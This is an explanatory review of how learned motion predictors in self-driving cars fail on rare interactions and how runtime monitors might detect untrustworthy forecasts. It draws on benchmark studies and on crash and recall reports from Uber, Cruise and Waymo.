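# Detecting when predictions of human motion cannot be trusted in autonomous driving

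## What does a motion predictor do, and when is a situation out of distribution?

Motion prediction forecasts where other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these forecasts because braking and steering take time, and a path that is clear now may have another car in it by the time the vehicle arrives. In most recent research, the forecasts come from a learned predictor, a neural network trained on recordings of real traffic. Learned predictors do well in ordinary traffic but can be badly wrong in rare situations, so other research tries to detect bad forecasts while the car is moving. Many of these papers describe the task as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognizing data from a different distribution than the training data. The driving literature uses the phrase in at least three ways, and a detector that works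 under one meaning may not help under another.

### One left turn, from sensors to plan

For example, a self-driving car, which the literature calls the ego vehicle, might approach a junction on a green light, intending to go straight. The traffic lights have no turn arrow, and an oncoming car is stopped in the middle of the junction, waiting to turn left across the ego vehicle's path. The other driver will go or wait depending partly on what the ego vehicle does, which makes the scene an interaction.

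Perception software first combines camera images, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to detect the waiting car and track its position, heading and speed. The predictor turns that track into possible futures. The planner uses these forecasts to exclude paths for the ego vehicle that could end in a collision, then selects a safe one from the rest (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

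Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that generates a tree of candidate manoeuvres, for example, and chooses the one with the lowest weighted sum of seven penalties, including those for time to collision, distance to other road users, passenger comfort and the speed limit. The forecast affects the penalties for time to collision and distance. If the forecast is that the waiting car will stay put, holding speed has a low total, but if a turn is given substantial weight, slowing down has a lower one. A wrong forecast can therefore put the car in danger even when perception is correct and the planner works as designed.

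### What goes in and what comes out

Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a driving scene by the observed tracks of everyone in it, the future tracks to predict and, where one exists, the map. For the waiting car, the predictor receives the car's recent positions, those of its neighbours (including the ego vehicle) and the layout of the lanes. The histories are short. In the public Argoverse 1 dataset, as De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) use it in *Forecasting the Past*, the network gets 20 positions covering two seconds and has to forecast the next 30, covering three. The map is usually a crop of 50 to 100 metres around the vehicle. Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out that developers train many of these models on clean, corrected tracks, while the tracks in a moving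 car are often noisy or incomplete.

A single forecast path would be a poor output. The waiting driver may stay or go, and the average of those two futures is a car that creeps halfway across the junction, which hardly anyone does. Predictors therefore output several paths with a weight on each. According to *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026), a popular way to do it is a Gaussian mixture:

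p(y | x) = w₁ N(y; μ₁, S₁) + … + w_K N(y; μ_K, S_K)

Here x is everything the predictor receives and y is the future path. Each of the K components is a bell-shaped distribution around a central path μ, with a spread S and a weight w. The weights add up to 1. For the waiting car, the mixture might give "stays" a weight of 0.9 and "turns" a weight of 0.1.

Training adjusts the network to make its average loss over all the scenes in the dataset as small as possible. A common loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to what really happened. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two possible outcomes, and in 100 recordings of this scene the driver waits 90 times and turns 10 times. If the forecast gives "turns" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 0.11 when the driver waits (−ln 0.9) and 2.30 when the driver turns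 (−ln 0.1), for an average of 0.33. If an overconfident forecast gives "turns" a probability of 0.01, the loss is almost zero when the driver waits but 4.61 when the driver turns, for an average of 0.47. The average loss is lowest when the forecast probabilities match the frequencies in the data. But because the average covers the whole dataset, a kind of scene that makes up one recording in 10,000 has only one ten-thousandth of the weight in it.

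### Measuring a forecast's error

Papers mostly report errors in metres. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the forecast period, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of that period. Suppose the waiting car does turn, and has travelled 1, 4 and 9 metres after one, two and three seconds. For simplicity, we measure all distances along its path.

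| Time | Actual position | "Stays" path | Error | "Turns" path | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 1 m | 0 m | 1 m | 1.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 4 m | 0 m | 4 m | 5 m | 1 m |
| 3 s | 9 m | 0 m | 9 m | 10.5 m | 1.5 m |

The "stays" path has an ADE of (1 + 4 + 9) / 3 ≈ 4.7 m and an FDE of 9 m. The "turns" path has an ADE of 1 m and an FDE of 1.5 m. According to *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, the most common convention is to score only the closest of the predicted paths (minADE and minFDE). Under this convention, the forecast has a minADE of only 1 m, even though it gave the path the car took a probability of just 0.1. A planner that acted on the path with probability 0.9 would have been off by 4.7 m on average. This is one way a forecast with low benchmark error can mislead a planner.

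### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

A learned predictor depends on which situations occurred in its training data, p(x), and what people did in them, p(y|x). Either distribution can change once the car is on the road, and the forecast can also fail when neither has changed.

**The inputs may be unfamiliar, meaning that p(x) has changed.** The waiting car might be at a junction whose layout does not appear in the training data, or in a city where no training data were recorded. The Shifts dataset, which De Vita and colleagues use, is built to test this. Its test portion includes Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, which are absent from the training portion, along with rain, sleet and snow.

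How much such changes increase prediction error depends on the change. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) re-splits about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset so that one kind of scene appears only at test time. One split sets aside the 15% of scenes with the most road users who had no bearing on the ego vehicle's behaviour, then deletes those road users, which ideally should not change the ego vehicle's forecast. Across five predictors, one of them a deliberately naive baseline, minADE was on average 24% higher on these scenes than on the validation scenes, compared with 0.4% higher for a random split. Some of the 24% may be because busy scenes are harder to predict anyway. The rate of predicted collisions fell by 22%, probably because there were fewer road users left to collide with.

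**The scene is familiar, but people respond to it differently, so p(y|x) has changed.** Suppose drivers in one town customarily let the first left-turning car go as soon as the light turns green. The junction looks like thousands in the training data, and so do the waiting car's position and speed. Only the driver's behaviour differs. Perhaps six in ten turn immediately, whereas the predictor learned a rate of one in ten. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) uses the standard name for this, concept shift, and describes a parallel case in traffic signals, where the same number of vehicles in each lane leads to very different traffic over the following minutes.

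A detector that examines only x would miss this change. A single early turn is also weak evidence, since one driver in ten turned early in the training data too. Repeated early turns are needed to show that the frequency has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) accordingly lists both single unusual inputs and shifts in aggregated data among what a monitor needs to detect.

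Real changes usually affect both the predictor's input and what follows it. Snow, for example, alters both the tracks that reach the predictor and the gaps that drivers accept. Some experiments also combine the two kinds of change. De Vita and colleagues removed left turns from the Argoverse training data and then treated left turns as out of distribution. A car that has stood still for two seconds has much the same history whether or not it then turns, so for our waiting car this removal would change what follows the input more than the input itself.

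**A prediction can fail without any distribution shift.** The driver who turns may be the one in ten expected to turn. The scene is familiar, people respond to it as they always have, and the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are correct, but the "stays" path is still 4.7 m off.

Large errors are common on ordinary test sets. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports the errors of two predictors on three standard datasets. In every combination, the errors fall into a low group and a high group, and the high group contains between 5.9% and 42.3% of them. The paper labels the high group "high-risk" based only on the size of the error, so the label does not imply danger.

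*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) concludes that monitors in general should be judged by whether they discard wrong predictions, and calls inputs on which the model fails "out of model scope". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) builds on this in work on spotting runways from a landing aircraft. It stresses that a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs and fail on some familiar ones, an argument that isn't specific to runways.

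Papers on driving use "out of distribution" in different senses. De Vita and colleagues call a case out of distribution when its city, weather or manoeuvre was missing from training. Guo and colleagues use the term when the distribution of prediction errors has changed. They produce this change by slightly altering a single frame of a vehicle's history, so that its motion still looks normal to a person. The two groups study different problems, so a reader learns very little from comparing their scores.

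### Two kinds of uncertainty

A predictor's stated uncertainty is not enough to warn that a situation is out of distribution, because it can reflect two different conditions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from people's behavior. Given everything the predictor receives, a waiting driver might still go or stay, and more recordings of the same kind would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which Farid and colleagues attribute to the unavoidable errors of learning from a finite set of driving logs. More data from an unfamiliar junction would reduce the epistemic uncertainty there.

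The weights and spreads of a Gaussian mixture mainly express aleatoric uncertainty. A 99/1 split between "stays" and "turns" may be a guess if the junction is unlike any in the training data, while a 50/50 split may be a well-informed forecast about an undecided driver. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers often train several networks separately and measure how much their forecasts disagree. De Vita and colleagues argue that uncertainty methods often conflate the two kinds.

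### Scoring a detector

Most detectors score each scene and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by an engineer. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, and the false-negative rate is the share of real failures that don't. Lowering the threshold reduces missed failures but increases false alarms. Farid and colleagues note that a detector that always raises an alarm would miss no failures but would make the car useless.

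AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless scenes score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 83%.

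A car has to run at one threshold, though, so some papers add the false-positive rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the positive cases and then count the false alarms. If that setting flags 95 of 100 failures and also 400 of 1,000 harmless scenes, the figure is 40%, which a decent-looking AUROC can hide. (How these rates translate into alarms per hour depends on how rare failures are.)

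The definition of a positive case matters at least as much as the score. De Vita and colleagues report an AUROC of 71.0% on Shifts, against 56.8% for the best earlier method in their comparison. That is a clear gain in recognising new cities and weather, but the score does not measure how well the detector identifies bad forecasts.

Detectors that monitor a stream of data also need a measure of detection delay, the time between a change in the situation and the alarm. Guo and colleagues pair it with a false alarm rate, defined as one divided by the average time to an alarm when nothing has changed. At ten frames a second, a rate of 0.002 per frame means a false alarm about every 50 seconds.

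### Do driving systems still contain a predictor?

The discussion so far assumes that a monitor can inspect the forecast, but some companies have moved towards a single network that goes from sensor data to a driving plan. In March 2025, Abdel Madjid and colleagues still described Waymo's system as modular, with components tested one by one. By December, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) described one large model trained end to end. That model still produces explicit intermediate results, including predictions of other road users' behaviour, and a separate onboard layer checks the paths it generates for the vehicle. Slides by Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, also list "agent predictions" as an output beside the driving actions. These are the company's own accounts and give no detail on how the checking layer works.

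NVIDIA runs a safety-certified perception and planning stack in parallel with an end-to-end system that uses its Alpamayo model. The Mercedes-Benz CLA has both. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes Alpamayo as a model that takes camera images, the ego vehicle's recent motion and a text prompt, writes out a chain of reasoning and produces a path for the ego vehicle. Tesla goes furthest toward end-to-end driving in its public statements. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's head of AI contrasts the company's end-to-end network with rivals' systems, which separate perception, planning and control.

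If a network explicitly forecasts where the waiting car will go, a monitor can compare that forecast with the car's actual position a second later and compute the error. If the network outputs only the ego vehicle's path, there may be no such forecast to check. The monitor must then rely on the input, the plan and the network's internal activity. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses two of the simpler options as baselines. One monitor learns to reconstruct camera images from 630 ordinary scenes and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is unusually high. The other works from the region that the ego vehicle could reach within two seconds.

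So far, there is only weak evidence that using a network's internal activity makes failure detection more accurate. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors on VAD, a research network for end-to-end planning, and counted a plan as failed when its ADE exceeded 2 m. A monitor trained on 512 internal planning features reached an AUROC of 0.868. One that used only 24 numbers describing the ego vehicle's state, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features brought no statistically clear improvement. Because ADE is computed partly from the planned path, they repeated the test with failures such as coming too close to another road user, and again found no clear gain. The result comes from one planner on one dataset, nuScenes, where earlier work had found the ego vehicle's own motion to be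 unusually informative.

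## Why do learned predictors fail on rare interactions?

Training and testing both average over many scenes, so rare ones count for very little. Networks also learn patterns that accompany the right answer without causing it, and their forecasts can omit one of the ways an interaction might end. More data seems to help, but much of the evidence for this is also averaged over many scenes.

### The average hides the tail

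Suppose a predictor has an ADE of 0.5 m in 999 scenes out of 1,000 and 10 m in the remaining one. Its mean ADE is 0.5095 m, less than 1 cm worse than if the ADE were 0.5 m in every scene. Halving the rare error to 5 m would lower the mean by half a centimetre, and so would taking half a centimetre off the error of every ordinary forecast. Training to minimise mean ADE would therefore give about equal weight to the two improvements, but they are very different for a planner, since 5 m is longer than most cars. The log-likelihood loss is also an average over scenes.

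The rate may be even lower than one in 1,000. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for difficult scenes, such as cyclists losing control nearby or other road users breaking traffic rules at a junction. Automatic filters selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or 0.03% of all the driving, spread over 11 categories.

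*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual metric can completely miss a problem in risky scenes. It scored about 170,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for risk, using measures such as speed, acceleration and time to collision. Drivers usually brake in time, so a recording can look harmless even if the situation was dangerous. The score therefore also covered what would have happened if a road user had continued along the lane at constant speed. *SafeShift* kept the riskiest 20% of scenes for testing and trained predictors on the rest. The test scenes therefore differ from the training scenes in their inputs. They also differ in how people respond to those inputs, because the score depends partly on the recorded future.

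MTR, which led Waymo's public leaderboard at the time, had nearly the same ADE on risky scenes (0.74 m) as on ordinary ones (0.72 m). But its forecast paths collided with the recorded paths of other road users more than twice as often, at 0.100 collisions per forecast path compared with 0.044. Some of this increase arises because road users are closer together in the risky scenes. Even the recorded paths "collided" more often there, at a rate of 0.017 instead of 0.005, though many of these were presumably tracking errors or near-contacts, since the dataset contains few real crashes. After subtracting the recorded rates, the collision rate still more than doubled, from 0.039 to 0.083.

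The same ADE of 0.74 m can be harmless if the forecast places a car slightly too far along an empty lane, and serious if the forecast path runs through a cyclist. We also can't tell from the experiment how much of the error came from leaving risky scenes out of training, because those scenes may be hard even for a predictor trained on them.

### Patterns that merely accompany the right answer

Some predictors fail because they learn to rely on signs that an action has begun rather than on its causes. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a network that forecasts braking when it detects a brake light. This rule would be right in nearly every training example. But people brake because of a stop sign or a slower car ahead, and the light comes on only once they have started braking, so the forecast would be accurate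 but too late to be of much use. A predictor that receives only tracks can't detect brake lights, but it could rely on the car's first slight slowing in the same way.

They suggest two reasons why networks learn such rules. A large network can represent many rules that fit the training data, and the data alone do not determine which one matches how drivers decide. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network step by step, may then settle on a rule based on an easily learned correlation if that rule gets most examples right. The brake light is an illustration, not a measured result, but many of their own predictor's large errors involved vehicles that had stopped or were crawling at stop signs or in congestion, where the rule "cars keep moving" fails.

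Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, tested more directly whether predictors depend on things that should not matter. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user who might influence the ego vehicle's driver. The researchers kept every road user marked by at least one of the five, on average 13% of those in a scene, and deleted the rest. They then used several predictors to forecast the ego vehicle's path in the edited scenes. If the labels are right, the driver would have done the same thing without the deleted road users, so the forecast should not change.

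The deletion raised the average minADE of MultiPath++, one of the leading predictors of the time, by only about 5%, from 0.376 m to 0.395 m. This average understates the effect because the forecast improved in 43% of scenes, which offset much of the damage in the others. Roelofs and colleagues also measured the absolute change in error, which averaged 0.141 m per scene, or 37.5% of the original error. Across six versions of three predictors, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%. The error changed by no more than 0.1 m in most scenes, but by more than 1 m in a small number and by as much as 8 m in a few. In one scene the ego vehicle turned right, but after the deletion none of the forecast paths included a right turn.

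There are at least two explanations for this. The networks may have learned correlates, such as a link between the number of parked cars in a distant car park and what the ego vehicle does. Some forecasts also did not follow the road layout once the other cars were deleted, which suggests that the network had been inferring the road's position from the traffic and making too little use of the map. Alternatively, nearly empty scenes may just be unusual in the training data. Deleting only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones reduced the average change across models from 0.131 m to 0.051 m. I would expect this under either explanation, because deleting fewer cars removes fewer correlates and leaves a more ordinary scene.

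The predictors in that test are now four years old, but the similar deletion in *ControlledShifts* points to the same sensitivity in newer work.

### When one outcome disappears from the forecast

Two cars approaching a merge can pass through it in either order. A predictor that forecasts both cars jointly should normally include both orders until one becomes impossible. Researchers call it mode collapse when the same car goes first in every forecast even though the other order is still possible.

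In *Mode Collapse Happens*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Hugenholtz (2024) measured how often this happens on nuScenes. Most pairs of cars in a recording never get in each other's way. Of 16,756 pairs, only 351 (2.1%) started on separate paths, later shared one, and reached the shared stretch within six seconds of each other. The tests used only the 41 of these pairs in the ordinary validation data, so any failures occurred without a deliberate distribution shift.

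The method identifies who goes first by tracking an imaginary line between the two cars. The line rotates clockwise if they pass in one order and anticlockwise if they pass in the other. At each time step, a small simulation speeds one car up and slows the other down, within the limits of comfortable driving, and then swaps their roles. If both versions avoid a collision, both orders are still possible, and a set of forecasts that lacks either order counts as collapsed.

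The main predictor in the test was AgentFormer, which outputs five joint futures for the whole scene. Hugenholtz compared it with a constant-velocity model, which projects each car forward at its current speed and heading, and with an "oracle" that is given the route each car will take but not its speed.

| Predictor | Most likely future has the right order | At least one future has the right order | A possible order is missing |
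| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 89.3% | 69.8% |
| Constant velocity | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Oracle | 86.0% | 100% | 18.6% |

The constant-velocity model picked the right order more often than the neural network, AgentFormer, but 41 pairs are too few to rank the two with any confidence. The constant-velocity model predicts only one future, so it always misses the alternative order. AgentFormer's errors at the last moment when both orders were still possible are more worrying. Its most likely future had the wrong order in four of the 41 pairs (about 10%), and in two of those four, none of its five predicted futures had the right order.

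The collapse rate of 69.8% overstates the problem because it counts every physically possible order, including those that have become very unlikely because one driver is clearly giving way. Five futures also can't cover every combination in a busy scene. Three independent pairs of interacting cars can pass in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the number doubles with each further pair. Even the oracle, which is designed to cover as many orders as possible, missed one 18.6% of the time.

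Training and scoring can make the problem worse. According to Roelofs and colleagues, methods that do well on minADE may use several of their forecasts for different speeds of the same manoeuvre instead of covering different manoeuvres. This improves the average score because most cases involve common manoeuvres.

Mode collapse also helps explain why a predictor may fail without warning. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes failures as often silent, meaning that the predicted paths look plausible and the stated uncertainty does not rise. If the waiting car gives way in all five predicted futures, the spread between them reflects only how it might give way, so the forecast can look very certain.

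### Does scale cure the problem?

If rare scenes suffer from a lack of examples, then the obvious answer is to collect more data and train larger networks on it. The largest public test of this comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models of the same basic design, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using a dataset of 447,000 hours of human driving. The amount of computation varied by a factor of more than 100. The loss on held-out scenes fell steadily with computation, and this formula fitted it well:

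L(C) = a·Cᵇ + L∞

Here C is the computation spent on training, b is a negative number, and L∞ is a floor that more computation would not get below. Baniodeh and colleagues think this floor is more likely due to the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and simple inputs, all of which can be improved, than to people's inherent unpredictability. If unpredictability is the cause, no predictor with the same inputs could do better.

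The minADE fell as well. The researchers also adapted the models to drive the ego vehicle in 30-second simulations, and the larger ones failed less often. This is encouraging for rare cases because the simulated scenarios were chosen to be interesting and diverse. However, a run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. The larger models could therefore have failed less often mostly because they kept closer to the human driver's distance, and the total doesn't show whether collisions in rare interactions changed.

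Under the study's most efficient recipe, ten times the computation goes with a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples. If one kind of merge makes up one example in 10,000, the network sees about 2.8 times as many of those merges, but their share of the average loss stays the same. The extra examples can still help because they are more varied and a larger network has more room to treat unusual merges separately. Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge that driving straight and other less interesting behaviour dominate their data, and they suspect that their models need so much data partly because they have to learn less common behaviour.

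One of their metrics, mean average precision, does give uncommon manoeuvres more weight. It sorts the recorded futures into eight groups, including left and right U-turns, and averages over the groups, so U-turns count as much as driving straight. This score improved when the researchers drew more sample futures from the same network, up to 1,024 per scene, before condensing them to six, because larger samples are more likely to include rare outcomes. If the network gives an outcome a probability of 1%, eight independent samples will miss it 92% of the time (0.99⁸), whereas 1,024 samples will almost certainly include it. However, sampling can't recover an outcome to which the network gives almost no probability, and the condensing step may still discard a rare one. The gains from extra samples also levelled off for each model, after which larger models did better for the same computation.

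More training data has also made predictors less sensitive to irrelevant traffic. When Roelofs and colleagues trained the same design on increasing shares of the dataset, starting at 10%, both the average error and the relative effect of deleting irrelevant road users fell. This is fairly direct evidence that extra data helps with more than the easy cases, although the effect of deletions is also an average.

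A lower average displacement error (ADE) does not reliably mean better driving in rare scenes. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu and colleagues had experts rate three possible paths for the ego vehicle in each rare scene, on a scale from 0 to 10. A model's planned path scores well if it stays close to a highly rated one. Among 19 submissions to the public leaderboard, ADE was only loosely related to the experts' ratings. WayNet had one of the lowest ADEs but a worse rating than most of the others, while HMVLM had a mediocre ADE and one of the best ratings. These models plan the ego vehicle's path and do not have to forecast anyone else's, so the result applies to motion predictors only by analogy. It does suggest that a scaling curve for ADE is a poor substitute for one measured on rare scenes.

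### Training for the tail

Researchers can also change the average itself, most simply by giving rare scenes more weight. If the one scene in 1,000 from the earlier example had 100 times the weight of each other scene, it would account for about 9% of the total weight instead of 0.1%.

Extra training weight can distort the forecast, depending on which recordings receive it. The waiting driver, for example, turns in 10 out of 100 recordings. If training gives every recording at this junction the same extra weight, the best forecast is still a 10% chance of a turn. If only the recordings with a turn get a weight of 9, those ten count as much as the 90 waits, and the network learns a probability of 50%. The ego vehicle would then slow down for many drivers who stay put.

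Stoler and colleagues tried two changes to MTR's training in *SafeShift*. One used the risk scores, both to weight the training examples and as an extra input. The other rewarded the network for giving more probability to whichever of its paths had the fewest collisions with other road users. On the riskiest scenes, which remained absent from training, the results were as follows:

| Training of MTR | ADE | Predicted collision rate |
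| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.74 m | 0.100 |
| With risk scores | 0.74 m | 0.103 |
| With collision objective | 0.88 m | 0.093 |
| With both | 0.89 m | 0.086 |

The risk scores did not help on their own. Both changes together cut predicted collisions by 14% but raised ADE by 20%, and the collision rate was still almost twice the 0.044 that standard training achieved on ordinary scenes. For A-VRNN, a weaker predictor, the same combination reduced collisions by 6% and also improved ADE, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Because the network never trained on the riskiest scenes, the test shows only that emphasising moderately risky scenes carried over poorly to more dangerous ones. Weighting might work better when the training data include the rare scenes.

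There is some evidence that training on more rare examples helps. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, with 30,000 hours of driving, in which raising the share of rare scenarios brought significant gains. In *WOD-E2E*, fine-tuning on rare examples brought a small gain, raising the average expert rating from 7.14 to 7.22.

More recent work tries to improve rare cases without giving up average accuracy. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) describes each scene by what the ego vehicle is doing and the surrounding traffic, and keeps certain combinations out of training. A network might, for example, train on left turns and on crowded crossings but never on the two together. A leading predictor did 5.0% worse on new combinations in the easier version of the test and 14.7% worse in the harder one. The researchers then added components that let the network process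 different kinds of scenes differently, and trained it to estimate how difficult each scene was. The gaps shrank to 2.8% and 11.5%, which left more than three quarters of the gap in the harder test. Performance on familiar combinations also improved.

*SAIL* (2026) reports better accuracy on rare scenes and leading overall accuracy, on nuScenes and on the ETH/UCY recordings of pedestrians. During training, it groups similar examples and emphasizes the difficult ones, which it identifies partly by their prediction error and collision risk. Results on scenes selected for an older predictor's high error need some care, because some of those errors were bad luck. A new predictor will tend to do better on those scenes even if it is no better overall.

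Simulation could in principle supply as many rare interactions as needed, but the simulated people have to behave realistically. In 2023, *SafeShift* still described generating scenes with realistic behaviour, difficulty and frequency as an open problem. The *WOD-E2E* leaderboard allows a very rough comparison. Two entries, DiffusionLTF and UniPlan, build on the same architecture, but only DiffusionLTF used training data from the CARLA driving simulator. It scored 7.717, against 7.779 for UniPlan. Their other training data also differed, so this is weak evidence about simulation in general, but it shows no sign of a large benefit.

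All these methods help most when the problem is a shortage of examples, and less when people start to respond differently to a familiar scene. More recordings from elsewhere would only keep the learned probability close to 10% for the town where six in ten waiting drivers turn immediately. The network needs recordings from that town, and inputs that distinguish the town from everywhere else.

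## What do crash investigations and recalls show about mispredicted road users?

Tests on recorded traffic measure how large a predictor's errors are, but not what happens when a car acts on one. Crash investigations and recall filings show this for a handful of cases. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes independently, while companies write their own recall filings and send them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. A robotaxi recall is often just public notice of a software update that the company has already installed. None of these documents addresses whether a monitor could have caught the wrong prediction, so any answer must be inferred from the events they describe.

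### A pedestrian whose history kept disappearing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

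The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its forecast depended heavily on the label. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, labelled "other", and treated it as static. The forecast also used the object's past positions, but the software discarded them whenever the label changed.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
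| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
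| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time. The planner generated a path around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later the car could no longer steer clear. The system then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

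The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also faulted the car's perception, its prediction and the design of its emergency braking, and it listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk as one of the contributing factors. Even if the software had correctly labeled the person a pedestrian, it might not have predicted the crossing, because crossing outside a crosswalk was not among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. It could forecast such a crossing only from the person's measured velocity, and only if the label "pedestrian" persisted.

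It is hard to call this situation out of distribution, because neither the inputs nor people's behaviour had changed. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block. The designers had left this ordinary behaviour out of the forecast.

A monitor could have used two signals: the changing label and the gap between the forecast and her actual movement. At an assumed walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the forecast that she would stay still was wrong by 1.4 metres after one second. The NTSB estimated that full braking would have stopped the car in time if it had begun within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or by about 2.1 seconds before impact. The label had changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, which left about two seconds to begin braking. When the labels stopped alternating, 2.7 seconds before impact, only 0.6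 seconds remained. However, a monitor that relied on the system's own tracks would have lost its evidence at each change of label, just as the predictor did.

The car might have avoided the woman by slowing down without stopping. Volvo, which built the vehicle, simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. In the simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking activated 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, because the slower car gave her time to get clear.

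Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking switched on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software forecast the crossing correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result is encouraging, but the simulation tested the software on the same crash that prompted the changes.

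### A bus and a towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. The software wrongly concluded that the front section was still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car responded to the predicted motion of the front section, which it could no longer detect, instead of the actual motion of the rear section.

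Cruise attributes the crash to prediction, but the error was also partly one of perception, because the software misjudged what the hidden section was doing at that moment as well as what it would do next. Cruise updated all 300 affected systems within two days and said the problem would not recur, but neither document explains what the update changed.

Cruise calls the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable" and says its cars met such buses every day, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar scenes might not have raised an alarm. According to the filing, the problem came from new software released on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. Cruise also points out that its cars had driven over a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind, but some of those miles presumably came before the faulty release, so the total is a poor guide to how often that release failed.

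Comparing the forecast with the visible rear section of the bus would have been more promising. If the bus slowed at 2 m/s² while the software expected a constant speed, the predicted position would be wrong by 1 metre after one second and 4 metres after two. Cruise published neither the distance between the vehicles nor a timeline, so it is impossible to calculate whether this error would have appeared soon enough.

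In the Waymo case, the road user itself was unusual. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving in the central turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had riders, and nobody was hurt.

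Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the problem to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces that error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Neither document gives the path the software predicted. The predictor may have relied too much on the direction the pickup was pointing, though Waymo does not confirm this. The company updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January but does not describe the fix.

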